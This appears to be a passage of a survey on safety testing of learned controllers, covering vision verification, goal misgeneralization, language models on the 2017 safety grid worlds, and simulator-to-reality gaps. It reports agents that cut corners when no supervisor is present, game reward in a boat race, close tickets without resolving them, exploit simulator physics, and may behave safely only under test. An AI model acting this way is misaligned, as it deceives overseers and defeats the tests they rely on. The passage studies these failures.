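Testing can miss rare failures, so some researchers try to verify camera-based controllers mathematically. A common example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A camera on an aircraft's wing photographs the taxiway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle, and a simple controller steers.

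*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compares this kind of system with an ideal version that receives the aircraft's true position. It maps the starting positions from which each version leaves the runway. The camera version fails from more positions, particularly near the left and right edges. Both versions use the same controller, so the extra failures come from the vision system, whose effect CRAX could not isolate as cleanly.

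Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated the probability of failure, defined as the aircraft straying more than 8 metres from the centre line or turning more than 35 degrees. They replaced the camera and the network with a table, based on 11,108 images, of how often the network mistakes one position for another. This gave them a small finite model of the aircraft, much like a grid world in which the agent sometimes misreads its own cell, and a program can compute the probability from that model.

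Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted headings into three classes, and the table shows that the network's errors were uneven across them. The network correctly classified 95.7% of images from one class but only 51.6% from another, and it mistook 37.7% of the latter for the third class.

The calculation assumes that the images are drawn independently from conditions that stay the same. If the aircraft stayed in the poorly recognised class for five images and the errors were independent, the same mistake would occur five times in a row about 0.8% of the time. If low sun caused the mistake and lasted through all five images, the figure would be close to 37.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it an important task for future research.

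They also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images pass. When one fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. If the images were independent, three failures in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time. Lasting glare would make such runs far more common, but as long as the check catches the glare, the aircraft stops instead of crashing.

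Worst-case analysis does not use probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts by letting the network return any estimate, however wrong. This approach needs no images and covers every kind of correlated error, but a controller that receives arbitrary estimates can steer anywhere, so a useful guarantee requires some assumption about the network.

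Another approach gives the verifier a model of the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used a neural network to draw the runway as it would appear from any position, which let a verifier follow the whole loop from position to image to steering. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, built an image model whose only variation comes from a few physical conditions, such as lighting, each with a stated range. Their proof must hold for every sequence of conditions within those ranges, so it covers a long run of bad images without assuming that errors are independent.

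Akinwande and colleagues applied their verification procedure to an emergency-braking task. On a greyscale version, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the possible states undecided, while the new procedure decided every state using the same image model. On a colour version that nobody had verified before, it decided over 80% using their own image model. "Decided" includes regions where the procedure found a failure, so these percentages do not measure how often the brakes work. Akinwande and colleagues note that a guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful. For example, a proof that covers every level of lighting does not cover a wet lens unless the model can generate images seen through one.

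## Whether the agent learned the intended rule or one that matches it only in the test

An agent can see every hazard clearly and behave well in a test without having learned the intended rule. In a small world, several rules often lead to the same moves, so a test that records only the moves doesn't show which rule the agent learned. The agent may behave differently in a larger world, where those rules lead to different moves.

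### One layout, several rules

In the 2017 lava world, the agent always trains on the same map, where a bridge leads past the lava to the goal. It could learn to

- repeat a memorised sequence of moves,
- follow the row where the bridge was,
- follow the route farthest from where the lava was, or
- look at where the lava is and walk round it.

Any of these rules can bring the agent to the goal in training. The test then moves the bridge up or down by one cell, so an agent that repeats its old moves or keeps to the old row may walk into the lava. One that always kept well clear of the lava may survive. Leike and colleagues accept both this and watching where the lava is as solutions. An agent that passes the test could therefore be following either rule, but if the bridge moved by three cells, only watching the lava would be reliable.

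The 2017 agents' averages on the changed maps, −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, combine two kinds of failure, entering the lava and running out of time. In Çağatan and Zhao's version of this world, a language model that entered the lava on its fifth move scored −55. An agent that runs out of time after 100 steps scores −100. If the 2017 agents that entered the lava did so about as quickly, at least 39% of Rainbow's test episodes and 52% of A2C's ran out of time. An agent that kept its skills and followed the old row would not have run out of time so often, which suggests that the new map disrupted the networks' choices more generally.

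With only one training map, nothing in the agent's experience favours the intended rule over another that produces the same route. Suppose a board has 40 open cells and the agent's usual route crosses ten of them. If four moves are possible in each of the other 30 cells, about 10¹⁸ policies produce that route. They all earn the same training reward, so the reward can't determine which one a network learns, although the result isn't random.

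### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The first experiments to demonstrate it used CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and only collecting the coin earns a reward. Agents trained on enough levels learned a nearly optimal policy for every level the program could generate, but on all of those levels, running to the right worked as well as trying to collect the coin.

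In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on images of the game with the coin in its usual place, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained without any moved coins missed it less often, so they had not ignored it completely.

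A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 training levels. It reports that an agent generalised correctly after also practising, without reward information, on levels where the coin was in a different place.

The 2% figure does not apply to every task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues put cheese in the top right corner of every training maze, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

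Different parts of one agent can also learn different rules. The CoinRun agents used PPO, which trains an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. On 950 game images, the critic's estimates were high near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept running right in all 114 trials, even though the critic's estimate was highest beside the wall. An engineer who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

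A grid world made a more exact diagnosis possible. Langosco and colleagues treated every open cell as a possible goal and calculated how probable an observed path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no goal. For an agent that walked to the goal's old position, the first probability was millions of times higher than the second. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere, the calculated chance that it was pursuing any goal was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so here a small grid can reveal something about an agent that a realistic setting would hide.

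### New situations on the same board

Running an agent for longer than in training can separate two rules, as moving an object can. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced the failure this way in a grid world in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" were both good rules.

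In a 200-step test, agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields it no longer needed and ate fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem, because the agent then saw boards without monsters.

In another of their grid worlds, the agent's own progress created the new situation. It earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, learning to chop faster always earned it more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree on most of its boards and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. A safety test of the clumsy agent would not have revealed this, because at that stage the agent rarely ran out of trees.

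Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a three-dimensional world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose wrongly, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count only the first result as goal misgeneralization, because their definition requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task.

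In a repeat of the CoinRun experiment, more varied training prevented the failure. But it is hard to know what to vary, because researchers can move the coin once they suspect that its position matters, but they cannot list everything that stayed constant during training. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these experiments show that it can happen but don't measure how often it does.

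### More features to latch on to in an image

Camera images make this ambiguity worse because they contain more features that might coincide with a hazard. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, while a 6-by-6 board has 36 cells. If each irrelevant number is high or low with even odds, independently of the others and of the hazard, the chance that a given number matches the hazard in all of ten training examples is 1 in 1,024. On average, about 12 numbers in the image would match by coincidence, compared with 0.04 on the board.

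More examples soon remove coincidences of this kind. After 20 examples, the expected number of matches in the image falls to about 0.01. But more examples do not help if two features always occur together. If every forklift in the training warehouse is yellow, even a million images will fit "avoid yellow things" and "avoid forklifts" equally well, and the robot may drive into a red forklift.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. Neither choice is wrong, because the agent could have earned the training reward by following either colour or shape.

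An agent can also base its behaviour on parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task, which is known as observational overfitting. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in levels where keys were scarce, and when tested in levels where they were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys drawn in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. It could not have chased these icons if it had received its inventory as a separate number instead of as part of the image.

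### Language models on the 2017 boards

Each of the four language models played Çağatan and Zhao's text versions of the boards, with 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world. The prompt gave the board, the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, but no goal, rewards or safety rules.

In the absent-supervisor world, a punished tile lies on the short route to the goal. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, R\*, by 30 points, but it lowers the observed reward, R, by 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor appears in half the episodes on average, and a mark on the board shows when it is there.

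| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap | Implied unsupervised crossings in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 14.40 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 14.70 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 17.10 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 13.50 | 45 |

The last column divides the gap by 30, because the two scores differ only when a model crosses the tile unsupervised. The supervisor was absent in about half the episodes, so the models must have taken the short cut in nearly all of those. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models also took it when the supervisor was present. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models exploited the supervisor's absence. The prompt contained no warning that the tile was forbidden, and a model that always took the shortest route would produce the same gap.

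In the boat race, the missing instructions seem to have lowered Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score, which was −9.06 without a stated goal and 21.96 when the prompt included an instruction to complete laps. The instruction closed just over half of the gap with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48.42 without it.

In the lava world, a model made the opposite kind of error: it had the right rule but misread the board. In one episode, GPT-5-mini planned to go round the lava but miscounted its column and moved up into a lava tile. It averaged −34.12 in that world.

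### A safe score from a misunderstanding

Qwen3-235B-Thinking is the clearest case of good behaviour for the wrong reason. It scored as safe in the off-switch world because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It scored 41.27 on hidden reward (R\*) but −1.64 on observed reward, because R\* leaves out the episodes in which the switch stopped the agent. A stopped agent ends a 50-step episode with −50, so the observed average implies that the switch stopped the model in about 47% of episodes, close to the intended half.

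The model moved straight onto the interruption tile without pressing the button that disables it, as the designers wanted. When the tile stopped it, the model wrote that the item "must have been picked up".

On this board the tile lies on the direct path to the goal, so "collect the item" and "ignore the off switch" lead to the same moves. Placing the tile off to one side would distinguish the two rules. A model that had learned to collect the item would detour to the tile and thus seek out interruption, which Leike and colleagues also count as unsafe.

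Low scores in this world are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −45.92 on the hidden score, which means it usually wandered until time ran out. That score is weak evidence of how it would treat an off switch it understood.

### What training on reward changed

The smaller Qwen2.5 models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on observed reward also learned to take the shortcut in the absent-supervisor world. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points of observed reward and 10 of hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward.

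Training widened the gap from 6 points to about 15 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from zero to about 15 for the 14-billion-parameter model. But it also raised the hidden score, from −56 to about 10 for the smaller model and from −62.5 to about 25 for the larger one. The small gap before training reflected incompetence rather than safety, because the untrained models rarely reached the goal and so had little chance to gain reward by taking the shortcut.

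Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the models settled on the first rewarding route and never found the safe one. When they prompted a model to explore, it did so at first but then returned to the short cut. Poor exploration may explain why a model crosses the tile when the supervisor is watching, but it cannot explain why a model crosses when there is no supervisor. By Gallego's figures, the short cut then earns 47 points of observed reward and the detour 41, so a model that had explored both routes thoroughly would still prefer the short cut.

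In the boat race, the observed reward is a poor guide to which rule an agent follows. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.07 points, only slightly more than the roughly 22 points the trained models earned by moving back and forth.

### Safety rules learned from warnings

Gallego's one-bit warnings gave models a second source of information for revising their instructions. In the absent-supervisor world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it should never step on the punished tile and that "no reward justifies entering one". Gemini 3 Flash reached a median hidden score of 41, the full score for the detour. Gallego also reports 41 for Claude in the text, but his results table lists a median of 25 over three seeds, with a range of 17 to 41.

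Because these instructions are in plain language, a person can check which rule the model has learned. They also show how closely the learned rules depend on the layout of the board. In the off-switch world, Claude learned to avoid the cell with the button because it was "a dangerous hazard", whereas the designers intended it to learn not to disable the off switch. Both rules lead to the same behavior while that cell is the only way to disable the switch, but the learned rule would not stop Claude from disabling it some other way.

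Gallego also built five text scenarios to match five of the grid worlds. In one, an agent could upgrade a database by a fast but irreversible method, and in another it could skim compliance documents when no auditor was present. He reports that the grid-world findings "fully replicate", because his method ended with a median of zero warnings in every scenario with both models.

The same training procedure worked when he applied it afresh, which is evidence that the method transfers but not that the learned policy does. The models learned new instructions for each scenario, and a rule about a cell on a board would not have helped them review documents.

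The results are less consistent for the three comparison methods, which were a fixed prompt, a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and revision based on reward alone. If a median of zero warnings counts as safe, a comparison method was safe in one version of a scenario (board or text) but unsafe in the other in 8 of 30 cases. With a fixed prompt, for instance, both models were safe in the boat race, but in the matching text scenario, where an agent handles support tickets, both closed all 50 tickets without resolving them.

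This is partly because some of the text scenarios changed the incentives. The table gives the visible reward for safe and unsafe behaviour in four of the five pairs. It leaves out the off-switch pair, where the reported scores exclude interrupted episodes.

| Grid world and text version | Board: safe / unsafe | Text: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, database migration | 43 / 45 | 46 / 48 |
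| Absent supervisor, compliance review (both unsupervised) | 41 / 47 | 39 / 27 |
| Boat race, support tickets | 10 / −5 | 10 / 30 |
| Whisky and gold, coding plugin | 44 / 1 | 43 / −3 |

These two pairs of tasks do not test whether the same problem has the same outcome in a new setting, because the two tasks in each pair have different incentives. When no supervisor is present, taking the short cut increases reward in the grid world, but skimming documents does not increase it in the compliance review. In the boat race, the safe direction earns more reward than the unsafe one, but in the ticket task the unsafe choice earns three times as much as the safe one.

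Three other features limit how far the replication's results apply to a robot with a camera. Gallego designed both the method and the scenarios, so he knew what each hazard was when he wrote the test. In each text scenario, the danger came from a single named action, such as "replace" or "shortcut", so one warning was enough to identify it. A robot that receives a warning while driving past a shelf would have to work out whether its speed, its route or a nearby person was the cause. Every observation was also text, so the models never had to find a hazard in an image.

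The warnings in the main experiments also had no false alarms or misses. Gallego tested false alarms by adding warnings to as many as half of the harmless steps. Average performance fell by 15%, but in the absent-supervisor world the hidden score dropped from 41 to 17, the score an agent gets by taking the short cut. He did not test missed warnings, which he expects to do more harm. A camera-based monitor would miss some hazards, and without a warning about a hazard, nothing would prompt the model to write a rule against it.

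### When the agent can tell that it is under test

A capable model might also learn the rule "behave safely during tests". Leike and colleagues compared this risk to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. Leike and colleagues' grid worlds have been public since 2017, so a language model may have seen descriptions of them in its training data. Çağatan and Zhao left the goals and rules out of their prompts partly to keep models from recognising a grid world and imitating safe behaviour.

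The absent-supervisor world can be used to measure this risk on a small scale, because a mark shows the agent when the supervisor is present. If the supervisor is present half the time, Gallego's route values give the average scores for three possible rules.

| Rule | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short cut | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| Take the short cut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 | 15 |
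| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 | 0 |

The gap is the same for an agent that ignores the supervisor and one that misbehaves only when the supervisor is absent, but their observed rewards differ. Çağatan and Zhao's 14-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 40 points and a gap of about 15. An agent that always took the short cut could not average more than 32 points. On these route values, the model must have avoided the tile in at least two thirds of supervised episodes and crossed it in nearly all unsupervised ones. The 7-billion-parameter model earned 25 points, which is consistent with ignoring the supervisor.

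The figures for the larger model are approximate and come from training that had not fully converged. The cue was also much more obvious than any that would reveal a realistic test, and the model learned to use it because the reward depended on it. Still, a laboratory that tested such an agent only with the supervisor present could have seen it take the detour every time and score 41 on both measures, the same as an agent that never takes the short cut.

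## Whether a simulator's safety verdict can be checked against the physical world

An unsafe agent can pass a safety test because it behaves differently under test, or because the simulated world differs from the physical one. Engineers call this second problem the reality gap, and they measure it by running the same robot policies in a simulator and on hardware and comparing the scores. When the score is how often the robot finishes its task, the best recent simulators rank policies in nearly the same order as physical trials do. There is much less evidence on whether simulators predict how often a robot does harm.

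### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap between simulation and the physical world comes from how the simulator renders objects. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested Octo-Base, a robot-control network that had learned from real images. In one simulated task, it never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but it succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the colourings they made to match the real arm.

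Sensors add noise that many simulators leave out. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), the simulated robot always had its exact position, but the real robot's estimate was off by about 40 centimetres when it relied on its wheels and motion sensors, and by about 7 centimetres with a laser scanner.

Simulated physics also differs from real physics, especially in friction, contact and how motors respond. When Li and colleagues copied the real controller's settings into their simulator, the simulated arm missed a drink can while replaying commands that had worked on the real arm.

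People may be the hardest part to simulate because they react to the robot. In the main studies of navigation, object handling and driving, robots moved among cardboard boxes, handled objects on tables and in drawers, or drove on an empty track. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from human behaviour.

### Measuring whether a simulator predicts reality

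Kadian and colleagues judge a simulator by the correlation between simulated and real scores across several policies. If policy i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means the simulated score is a poor predictor of the real one.

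Li and colleagues added a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it finds the pairs that the simulator ranks in the wrong order and takes the largest difference in real-world performance among them. It then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping a good policy with a bad one therefore raises the MMRV much more than swapping two that are almost equally good.

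Here is an invented example with five policies, scored by the share of trials without a collision.

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The averages are 0.60 and 0.73, which gives r = 0.220 / √(0.173 × 0.300) ≈ 0.97. The simulator puts only C and D in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is (0 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 5 = 0.04. Both results suggest excellent agreement between the simulator and the real world.

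Suppose a company requires at least 65% of trials to be free of collisions. The simulator clears policies A, B, C and D, but only A and B meet the requirement in reality, so half of the cleared policies are unsafe. Neither measure penalises a simulator for overstating every policy's safety, so they can show which policy is safer but not whether it is safe enough.

A single policy that exploits a flaw in the simulator can also make both measures much worse. If E scored 0.97 in simulation instead of 0.40, r would fall to −0.06 and the MMRV would rise to 0.54.

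### Navigation and the sliding robot

Kadian and colleagues found such a flaw in Habitat, a simulator used for a 2019 navigation contest. They scanned a laboratory room with obstacles in three different arrangements and imported the scans into Habitat. Nine navigation models then made the same trips in the real room and in the simulator. There were 810 runs in all, and the half in the real room took 40.5 hours.

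Under the contest's settings, nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real-world success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a score that also rewarded short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

The main cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them in Habitat, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. The models had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. As in the boat race, the learned behavior exploited a loophole, but this one was in the simulator's physics rather than the reward function.

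Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for the path score from 0.603 to 0.875, and it cut the wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. The noise model apparently didn't match this robot, although adding noise had seemed more realistic.

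The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings with the same nine models and real runs that they used to measure the result. By a standard approximation, with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, even before allowing for the way the settings were chosen. The scores also measured navigation rather than safety, since a robot could collide up to 40 times and still succeed.

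### Matching the simulator to the scene

Li and colleagues compared three ways of ranking six policies for a robot arm without running them on the arm. The table averages the results over three tasks.

| Way of ranking the policies | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the actions in recorded demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| Simulator with randomly varied appearance | 0.78 | 0.143 |
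| Simulator matched to photographs of the real scene | 0.92 | 0.056 |

Li and colleagues matched the simulated scene to the real one by putting a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copying real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. Partial matching could be worse than none. In the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no matching and 0.142 when they matched the background and the drawer but not the arm. Matching all three lowered it to 0.050. They suspect that inconsistent scenes confuse the networks. The comparison used only three policies, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

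Matching the simulation to real conditions mattered even more in *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), which compared vision networks in simulation and on two kinds of robot. Networks that scored higher on a general simulated benchmark tended to do worse on four real robot tasks (correlation −0.475). In simulations built to mirror the real conditions, the correlation was 0.895. A grid world is more like the general benchmark than like these matched simulations.

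### A small car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared both driving failures and ordinary driving performance between simulation and a physical car. They built a digital twin, a close virtual copy, of a one-sixteenth-scale car and its 11-metre track. They trained three neural network designs to steer from camera images, once with simulated images and once with real ones. They did not move any trained network from one setting to the other, so the study tests whether a method transfers, not whether a trained network does.

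The networks drove without failing in normal conditions. Stocco and colleagues then corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness. Each network drove 95 corrupted laps in each setting. Severity ranges from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for permanently leaving the track near the start.

| Network | Left the track for good, simulated / physical | Average severity, simulated / physical |
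|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 41 / 57 | 6.0 / 8.2 |
| Chauffeur | 46 / 66 | 6.9 / 8.9 |
| Epoch | 65 / 68 | 9.2 / 9.4 |

The simulator ranked the three networks correctly but understated the danger of all three. Severity was the same in both settings for 58% of the corrupted laps, worse on the physical track for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%. For adversarial attacks, which add a pattern designed to make the network steer wrongly, the simulator overstated the danger. Chauffeur drove cleanly through four of 12 attacks in simulation and through all 12 on the physical track.

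Stocco and colleagues also looked at 86 disturbed laps that the car completed without fault in simulation. On the physical track it failed 25 of them, and in 21 it left the track and didn't recover. The false clearance risk was therefore 29%, higher than the 17.5% that Zhan and colleagues measured for household lights.

Stocco and colleagues tried to reduce physical testing by repeating only the laps on which the network had been least certain in simulation. This skipped 44 of the 86 laps but missed four of the 21 serious failures. They report the loss as 5%, a share of all 86 laps, but it is 19% of the serious failures.

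### Video models as test environments

In an ordinary simulator, someone has to build every object and set its weight and friction. Since 2025, researchers have tried replacing such simulators with a video model, a neural network that generates images of what would happen next. The robot policy receives an image and chooses a movement, the video model generates an image of the result, and the cycle repeats. *WorldGym* (2025) used one video model for many tasks and had a second model, trained on images and text, judge whether the robot had succeeded.

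In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than those in the physical trials.

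The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and distracting toys, then built the same scenes physically. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most and distracting toys least. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06.

Later results on ordinary performance are even stronger. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with real evaluations. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that such models are useful for ranking policies, even though the success rates they predict don't always match real ones.

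Video models could be especially useful for safety testing because no one can get hurt in a generated scene. The Gemini team created scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. In one, the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors lying inside. The physical robot did the same things when the team rebuilt these scenes with props.

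These examples show that a video model can find real hazards, but the team didn't report how often its warnings were right or how many hazards it missed. Low success rates in simulation don't provide a safety margin, because a robot that fails to pick up a knife there may succeed in reality. The model simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, too short to show harm that develops slowly.

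### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A laboratory can use a biased simulator if it measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. They ran a policy in many simulated scenes, repeated a random selection on the robot, and calculated

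estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the repeated scenes.

If 1,000 simulated trials average 0.80, and 60 of the scenes repeated in the real world score 0.12 lower on average than in simulation, the estimated real-world average is 0.68. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid with few trials, however poor the simulator is.

A poor simulator doesn't narrow the interval. If real and simulated scores vary equally and have correlation ρ from scene to scene, their difference has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real score alone. At ρ = 0.72 the factor is 0.56, so the simulator removes much of the uncertainty. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1, so even unlimited simulated trials don't narrow the interval.

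In the experiments, a robot arm had to pick up and place toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72. Combining 60 real trials with up to 700 additional simulated ones gave an interval 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more effort on the robot, by the paper's measure of trials saved. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%.

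When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of four starting positions, the second policy's correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict the smaller differences among those three. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same statistical method to scenes that a program reconstructs from images.

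These correlations compare scenes for one policy, whereas Jeon and Ye's correlation of 0.989 compares real and simulated evaluations of policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still predict poorly which scenes a particular policy will fail in. An engineer who wants to keep a robot away from dangerous situations needs to predict those scenes.

### Why harm is harder to predict than success

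Suppose a simulator gets the outcome wrong in two of every 100 trials. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time, the simulator's estimate will be off by at most 2 percentage points. But if the robot hurts someone in one of every 100 trials, the simulator could miss every case.

A few physical trials won't reliably reveal the mistake. If the true harm rate is 1%, there is a 55% chance that 60 trials contain no harm. If the simulator shows none either, the correction and the estimated harm rate are both zero. The confidence interval would still allow for some harm, but it would be wide compared with 1%.

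Averages can also hide harm that the score doesn't measure. Badithela and colleagues gave partial credit for a grasp and full credit for placing the object, so a robot could score well on average and still crush something fragile. They could have scored harm separately, but that estimate would have depended on very few events.

The policies that matter most for a safety decision are also harder to rank. Researchers often test a simulator on a mix of weak and strong policies, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. But a company choosing between two nearly finished products might be comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.3%. Li and colleagues warn that when real scores lie in such a narrow range, a little noise can drastically change the correlation (r).

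### Carrying a cost limit onto hardware

Researchers can train a policy to tolerate differences between the simulator and reality, as well as test whether its safety transfers. The usual method is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and weight during training so that the agent learns to cope with a range of physical conditions.

Training an agent on many versions of a simulator doesn't guarantee that it will stay within a cost limit, because the limit normally applies to the average over all the versions. Suppose a policy's cost is 5 on a rough floor and 35 on a slippery one, and each floor appears in half of training. The average is 20, which meets a limit of 25, but in a warehouse with a slippery floor the policy exceeds the limit by 10.

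A simple precaution is to train with a tighter limit, such as 15, but someone has to guess how much margin the robot will need. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin according to how uncertain the simulator's predictions are. At each step, the program tries the agent's action in several simulators with different physical properties. It measures how much their predictions of the next state vary, multiplies this by a chosen weight and adds the result to the cost. The agent therefore incurs extra cost only in situations where the predictions differ.

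The reasoning starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × average mismatch.

The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the fraction γ / (1 − γ) is 99, so small errors in each step can add up to a large difference in cost. Calculating the mismatch requires real data, so the method uses disagreement between simulators instead.

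Yarden As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a small race car and a four-legged robot. With ordinary domain randomisation, the policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a large margin on both machines. With the added penalty, they stayed within the limit on both. The four-legged robot performed about as well as before, and the car did better because its more cautious policy stopped overshooting the target. With a rival method, RAMU, the four-legged robot completed only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

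Trials on two machines, five of each policy on the car and ten on the legged robot, provide some of the most direct evidence that a safety constraint can still hold on hardware. The guarantee also requires the weighted disagreement between the simulators' predictions to be at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch between simulation and reality. If none of the simulators includes a loose carpet, they may all predict nearly the same outcome for a step that makes the real robot trip, and the penalty will be close to zero. The only test with camera images was a simulated pole-balancing task, in which the program calculated the penalty from the exact state rather than from the images.

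Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train an agent in a controlled environment where mistakes do no harm, then make it robust before moving it to an environment where actions may have different effects on safety. A 2024 conference paper with a nearly identical abstract names the technique in its title, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*. An agent whose moves sometimes go wrong in training has a reason to keep some distance from hazards, and that distance may also protect it when the floor is more slippery than expected. Zubia and colleagues prove that the transfer is safe under what they call a mild assumption, and report that their agents stayed safe in environments with changed dynamics.

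### Tests of shutdown

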